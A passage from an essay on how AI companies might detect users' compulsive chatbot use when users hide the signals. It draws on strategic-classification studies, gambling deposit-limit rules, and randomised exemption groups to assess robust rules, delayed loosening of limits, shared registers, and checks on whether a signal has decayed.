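| Weight (*β*) | How the company might arrive at it | Error from lost information | Error from poor use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the readings | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits to reacting less | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Updates until the weight fits the data | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
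| 1 | Uses data from before anyone hid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A company that sets its rule using old data, from before users began hiding signs of compulsion, does no better than one that ignores the readings. If it keeps re-estimating the rule as users adapt, it can settle on a weight of 0.68, which makes the best use of the readings it gets. It would do better with a weight of 0.59, because lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 adds almost no error in how it uses the readings, and even a small reduction leads users to hide less.

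Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 yields an improvement of only about 9%, which is hard to sustain. At 0.59, a user who scores 10 points above average gets 5.9 points of friction, although the company's data would by then justify 7.4. An analyst who pointed this out would be right about the current data, but if the company raised the weight in response, users would hide more and the improvement would disappear. The company therefore has to commit to the lower weight in a way that users believe, for instance by publishing a limit on how severe its responses can be.

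Frankel and Kartik expect competition to undermine this kind of restraint, because a college that uses test scores less than its rivals do puts itself at a disadvantage. Among AI companies, competition could instead make the response to signs of compulsion too weak, because a company that adds less friction probably keeps more of its heaviest users.

"Less" here means less than the data would justify once users have adapted. If the heaviest users are also the best at hiding, everyone's readings bunch together, and the company may need to react more strongly than it would to unmanipulated readings. For example, if natural behaviour and gaming ability have a correlation of 0.8 and signals are a quarter as easy to manipulate as in the table, the best weight is 1.14, which is still less than the weight of about 1.23 that the data would justify.

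The model covers responses that increase smoothly with the reading, whereas a lockout either happens or doesn't. A company can soften a lockout by shortening it or by imposing it on only some of the users who qualify. Frankel and Kartik mention earlier work that favours random decisions for this reason. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* objects that randomness defeats one purpose of openness, letting people know how an institution evaluates them. Users would also have good reason to resent a lockout decided by lottery.

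Any form of under-reaction disadvantages some of the users it is supposed to help. The company will respond to some compelled users more weakly than its evidence supports, so that its evidence about other users stays reliable.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A company can rely less on signals that users can easily change and more on the others. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

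Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. It was modelled on Kenyan lending apps, which use such records to decide who gets credit. Each week the app gave participants a task and paid them based on the phone use it recorded.

In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour, so Björkegren and colleagues could observe what they normally did. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the payment at random to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. They also taught participants how to change these behaviours, because real borrowers would eventually work this out for themselves.

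The final stage tested complete rules. One task offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the participant had a high income. A standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted income when nothing was at stake. A "strategy-robust" rule also accounted for how much people would change each behaviour to get the money. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator for their pay, while others knew only what the app was predicting.

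The standard rule for income rewarded calls and penalised outgoing texts. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that the number of calls was about 14 times as hard to change as the number of texts. The robust rule therefore cut the penalty on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters and the reward for calls by only 13%.

These are the typical errors across all the traits the app tried to guess, in dollars of misdirected payment per week:

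| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants didn't know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23% compared with keeping it secret. When the robust rule was disclosed, the error was 9.3% higher than under the secret standard rule, with a margin of error from about 1% to 18%. The robust rule clearly held up better when people knew how it worked, which is useful for a company that wants to explain its decisions.

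The signals in Kenya were very weak to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. The experiment is therefore evidence that a robust rule limits the damage from gaming, but weaker evidence that it can keep a good detector accurate. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure ($3.48 against $3.68) could easily be due to chance. The robust rule is slightly worse when nobody games, with an expected error of $3.74 against $3.66.

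Björkegren and colleagues compared their robust rule with regular retraining in a simulation designed to show how much damage gaming can do. The standard rule had an error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining made the rule alternate between dropping the easily faked signal and relying on it again once it had become accurate. The robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

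The robust method depends on knowing how hard each signal is to fake. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that even a small mistake about this can be ruinous in the worst case. The harm may be smaller in less extreme cases. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, reports a simulation that doubled the estimated difficulty of faking each behaviour and ignored how the behaviours interacted. The robust method's error rose from about 2 to 11, compared with nearly 4,000 for the standard rule.

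An AI company could measure these costs by paying volunteers to change one signal at a time, such as late-night use or the number of times they return after saying goodbye. It might also survey people about the costs. In their online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) report rules based on survey answers about hypothetical payments. For income, the survey-based rule had a predicted error of $3.64 under disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. The survey answers did not improve the rule for intelligence.

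Paid volunteers may be a poor guide to people who hide a compulsion. Someone who enjoys a challenge may find it easy to stay away from the assistant for a week, while a compelled user would find it very hard, so a week's absence would be a good signal. But it works only if the company can tell that the user hasn't just switched to another assistant.

A company also needs to know which users in its training data are compelled. The Kenyan researchers could ask people their income in a survey, but no comparably simple question reveals compulsion. If a company mislabels users in the training data, the resulting rule would flag the wrong people even if it were hard to game.

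### Giving users less reason to hide

A user has no reason to fake a signal if she expects the company to use it in her interest. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) develops a theory of this, in which a platform announces how it will learn from a user, makes repeated suggestions and updates its picture of her from her responses. A naive user reacts to each suggestion as if her reaction won't affect later ones. A strategic user considers what her reaction will teach the platform, so she might scroll past an interesting post to avoid a feed full of similar ones.

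A user's strategic behaviour can help the platform if both want similar things, because she is steering it towards what she likes. But the data then reflect how she behaves under one particular algorithm and can mislead the platform when it tries another. If an AI company collected its data while signals triggered only reminders, those data would poorly predict how people would behave once signals triggered lockouts.

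Cen and colleagues call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to act strategically and guarantees them some minimum benefit. The second condition is needed because a company could meet the first by ignoring the signals. They propose giving users a choice of algorithms and ways to send feedback. For an AI assistant, this could mean letting users choose how firmly it intervenes and letting them mark an intervention as mistaken without a penalty.

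They also doubt that a platform can solve the problem by waiting before it acts on new data. Users often care how a platform will use their behaviour but pay little attention to when. A delay may make the platform's rule harder to work out, but a user who already knows the rule still has a reason to hide their behaviour.

The theory assumes that users know exactly what the platform will do. In practice they have to trust the company, and they would soon stop trusting it if an assistant offered help and then used their answers to lock them out.

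#### Optional and graduated responses

Users have less reason to hide signs of compulsion when help is optional. In the earlier model, a user hides when *qL* > *k*. If she can dismiss an offer of help in a second, *L* is close to zero. For an unwilling user who wants the help, *L* is negative, so she gains by showing the signal.

A weaker response can help more people in total if fewer of them hide from it, even though people with a strong craving may decline it. In the earlier example, the company flagged 80 compelled users before anyone hid, and 32 after 60% of them did. Suppose a lockout helps 80% of the compelled users it reaches, and an optional offer helps only 40%. If 5% of compelled users hide from the offer, it reaches 76 and helps about 30, while the lockout reaches 32 and helps about 26. The lockout would have to help 95% of the compelled users it reached to match the offer, and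 it would also lock out 72 people who were never compelled.

These rates are invented, and the closest trials to providing real ones measured use rather than hiding. In the Detox study by Peña--Albert and colleagues, a randomly chosen comparison group of 114 people got no invitation to restore their limits. Compared with that group, the share of people who triggered a block on an average day rose by 36 percentage points among those who accepted the invitation. Fewer than half accepted, and the others did no better than the comparison group, so the temporary gain averaged only about 17 points across everyone invited.

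Detox's developers also tried harsher responses, such as blocking an app until the next day, and milder ones that only sent notifications, and they used the results and about 50 interviews to design the app. The published study doesn't compare the two approaches, so it can't show whether people were more honest with the milder one. Phone Dashboard, the app in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, included both limits that people could postpone and limits that they couldn't. But those limits applied regardless of a user's state of mind, so users had no compulsion signal to hide.

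Nguyen and colleagues argue for graduated responses to companion users that begin when several worrying behaviours recur together rather than after a single remark. This should reduce false alarms, but they have not tested such a system.

A graduated system can still encourage users to hide early signals if its last step is severe. Suppose a reminder makes a user worse off by 0.1 units and a lockout by 10, and each signal that triggers a reminder also raises her chance of a lockout by 5 percentage points. Showing the signal then makes her worse off by 0.6 units on average, of which 0.5 comes from the risk of a lockout. To keep the early signals informative, the company would have to make the last step optional too, or base it on something other than the remarks and habits that trigger the reminders.

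### Limits that loosen slowly

Before a craving begins, a user can also decide how an assistant should treat her during it. If she sets a limit herself, the company doesn't have to infer her state of mind later, and she gains nothing by appearing content. But she can also remove the limit during the craving. A common remedy is to let people tighten a limit immediately but make them wait to loosen it.

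Making users wait before a change to their limit takes effect works because people often give too much weight to the present. Suppose another hour of chat brings a user 3 units of pleasure tonight and 5 units of tiredness tomorrow, and she counts anything after tonight at half its value. Tonight she weighs the pleasure at 3 and the tiredness at 2.5, so she would remove the limit. If the change takes effect only tomorrow night, she halves the pleasure too and weighs 1.5 against 2.5, so she keeps the limit.

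Gambling regulators have let online gamblers lower their deposit limits immediately but made them wait to raise them. Germany's State Treaty on Gambling of 2021 sets a seven-day wait for raising a monthly limit. Britain's technical standards for online gambling have required a wait of 24 hours, after which the customer must confirm that she still wants the higher limit. Without that confirmation, a gambler who asked for a higher limit every night would get each increase the following night.

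These rules show that it is practical to make gamblers wait before a looser limit takes effect, but not how much gambling the wait prevents. Phone Dashboard provides better evidence. It delayed changes to a limit until the next day but let most participants postpone the limit for the evening. Those participants used about half of the time they had planned to give up, so delaying changes to the settings achieves much less if users still have a quicker way around them.

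If users have no quick way to override a limit, it also stops them when they have good reason to continue. In the earlier example of a woman with two deadlines in ten nights, a limit she could override was worth 5 units to her, even with three lapses. A limit she can loosen only a day in advance is worth 8 if she foresees both deadlines and books exceptions, but only 3 if she foresees just one. Delayed loosening therefore suits people with predictable evenings better than people who get work late at night.

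The right delay depends on how long a craving lasts. A day should be enough for someone who regrets her evening use by the next morning. A week gives more protection to someone who struggles for several days at a time, but it also makes anyone who has sincerely changed her mind wait a week. An AI company could let users choose the delay when they set the limit, and ask them every few months whether they still want it. The reminders Claude's users can schedule for themselves would fit this design if they became limits that took a day to loosen.

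A firm limit also gives people more reason to go elsewhere, as many self-excluded gamblers do. But the company still learns something from it that it couldn't learn from a detector, because a user who sets one states a preference and gives up some of her later freedom to act against it.

### Sharing information between services

Companies could share information to detect users who divide their time among several assistants. How much they share affects both what they can detect and the risks users face.

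The national self-exclusion registers in Sweden and Australia share little more than whether a person has excluded herself. Germany also applies a single monthly deposit limit across all licensed online operators, and a central file keeps a running total of each gambler's deposits. A gambler who splits her money among five operators therefore reaches the limit as quickly as one who uses a single site, and the operators don't have to exchange records of her individual bets.

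An equivalent total for AI assistants might be minutes of use. This would be a crude sign of compulsion because it would count time spent on work along with time spent seeking companionship. More revealing information, such as repeated attempts to quit or remarks about regret, would also be much more sensitive. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and some would stop if one company could pass its conclusions about them to another.

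Sharing flags also spreads mistakes. When compulsion is rare, most flags may be wrong. If companies pooled their flags, wrongly flagged users could no longer escape the added friction by switching to another assistant.

Pooling readings across companies also raises the stakes of each signal. Suppose three companies each react to their own readings with a weight of 0.5. By the earlier formula, the readings account for 80% of the variation in natural behaviour. If all three instead react to one shared reading and a user feels the combined effect, the effective weight is 1.5 and the figure drops to 31%. The shared reading might still be worth having because it covers more of the user's activity, but users would try harder to distort it, so the companies would lose some of what they gained by pooling.

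The users with the most to hide could also move to services outside the shared system. The system might then detect more people who split their use among the large companies, but miss some whom a single company could previously detect.

Companies could avoid much of this by sharing only what a user has asked them to share. A woman who wants to stop at eleven could set one limit for all her assistants, and the companies would need to exchange only that limit and her remaining time. Her phone could even add up the minutes without sending them to any company, though it would miss what she did on a laptop. Such a system wouldn't find people who conceal their use, but it would make it harder for someone to get around her own limit by opening another app.

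### Checking whether a signal has decayed

Any of these designs could fail without the company noticing, because a user who successfully hides signs of compulsion looks like one who has recovered. To tell the two apart, the company needs to know how people behave when those signs have no consequences.

The company could randomly choose some users, tell them that nothing they do will trigger friction for the next three months, and keep recording the signals. The Kenyan experiment did something similar in its control weeks, when the app told participants that they didn't have to do anything. If the exempt users don't know they are exempt, they will hide as much as everyone else, and the company will learn only what happens when the friction they expect doesn't occur.

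The company also needs a separate measure of compulsion. An outside researcher could survey both groups later and promise that the company will never see anyone's individual answers. The numbers below extend the earlier example of 1,000 users, in which the signal fires for 80% of compelled users and 10% of the others.

| | Exempt group | Friction, and users hide | Friction, and half of compelled users recover |
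|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled users, from the later survey | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Compelled users flagged | 80 | 32 | 40 |
| Others flagged | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| All flagged users | 170 | 104 | 135 |
| Recall | 80% | 32% | 80% |

A company that looked only at the number of flags would prefer the middle column, although the survey shows that nobody in it has recovered. The company also needs the exempt group, because a signal can weaken for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as the arrival of new users with different habits. If recall falls in both groups, the company should look for such a cause. If it falls only among users who face friction, they are probably hiding signs of compulsion.

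These checks require large samples when compulsion is rare. To detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70% reliably, a company would need about 290 compelled users in each group. That means surveying around 2,900 people per group if a tenth of users are compelled, and more than 190,000 if only 0.15% are. A large company could manage this, but it would probably have to settle for detecting bigger changes or focus on groups in which compulsion is more common.

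Self-reports can be wrong because some people are ashamed and others deceive themselves. These errors do less harm to the comparison if they affect both groups equally. The greater danger is that users who have experienced friction won't believe the researcher's promise and will answer more guardedly than the exempt group. Other outcomes can help check for this, such as whether users later delete their accounts, seek treatment or set firm limits for themselves. Each is an imperfect measure of compulsion, but a user hiding from the detector is unlikely to distort all of them in the same way.

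### Withholding friction from some users

A company that exempts a randomly chosen group of users from friction will detect signs of compulsion in some of them and deliberately do nothing, while benefiting from what it learns. Some of those users will be compelled, and friction might have helped them.

The case for exempting some flagged users from friction is strongest when nobody knows whether the friction works. Friction can interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong, teach compulsive users to hide, or send them to services with fewer safeguards. A company that imposes it on every flagged user is also running an experiment, but it won't learn the result without a comparison group. And if most flagged users aren't using the assistant compulsively, most of those exempted lose nothing.

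This argument doesn't extend to emergencies or to help that a user has requested. A company shouldn't withhold its response to signs of suicidal intent in order to measure a detector, and a user who sets an eleven o'clock limit should get it whichever group she is in. The experiment should cover only friction that the company would otherwise impose on its own initiative. Detox's comparison group is a reasonable model, since its members got no invitation but could restore their limits themselves at any time.

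Asking for consent respects users, but those who agree to take part may be more open than those who refuse, so the study could underestimate hiding. The company can reduce this problem by asking for consent before assigning groups, which keeps the groups comparable even if neither represents all users. It can also keep each exemption short, have an independent board review the study, and end it early if the exempt group is clearly doing worse.

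If a survey answer shows that an exempt user is desperate to stop, the researcher can't alert the company without breaking the promise of confidentiality that led the user to answer honestly. The researcher can instead give every participant the same information about limits and treatment at the end of the survey. That way, the user is offered help and has no reason to regret telling the truth.
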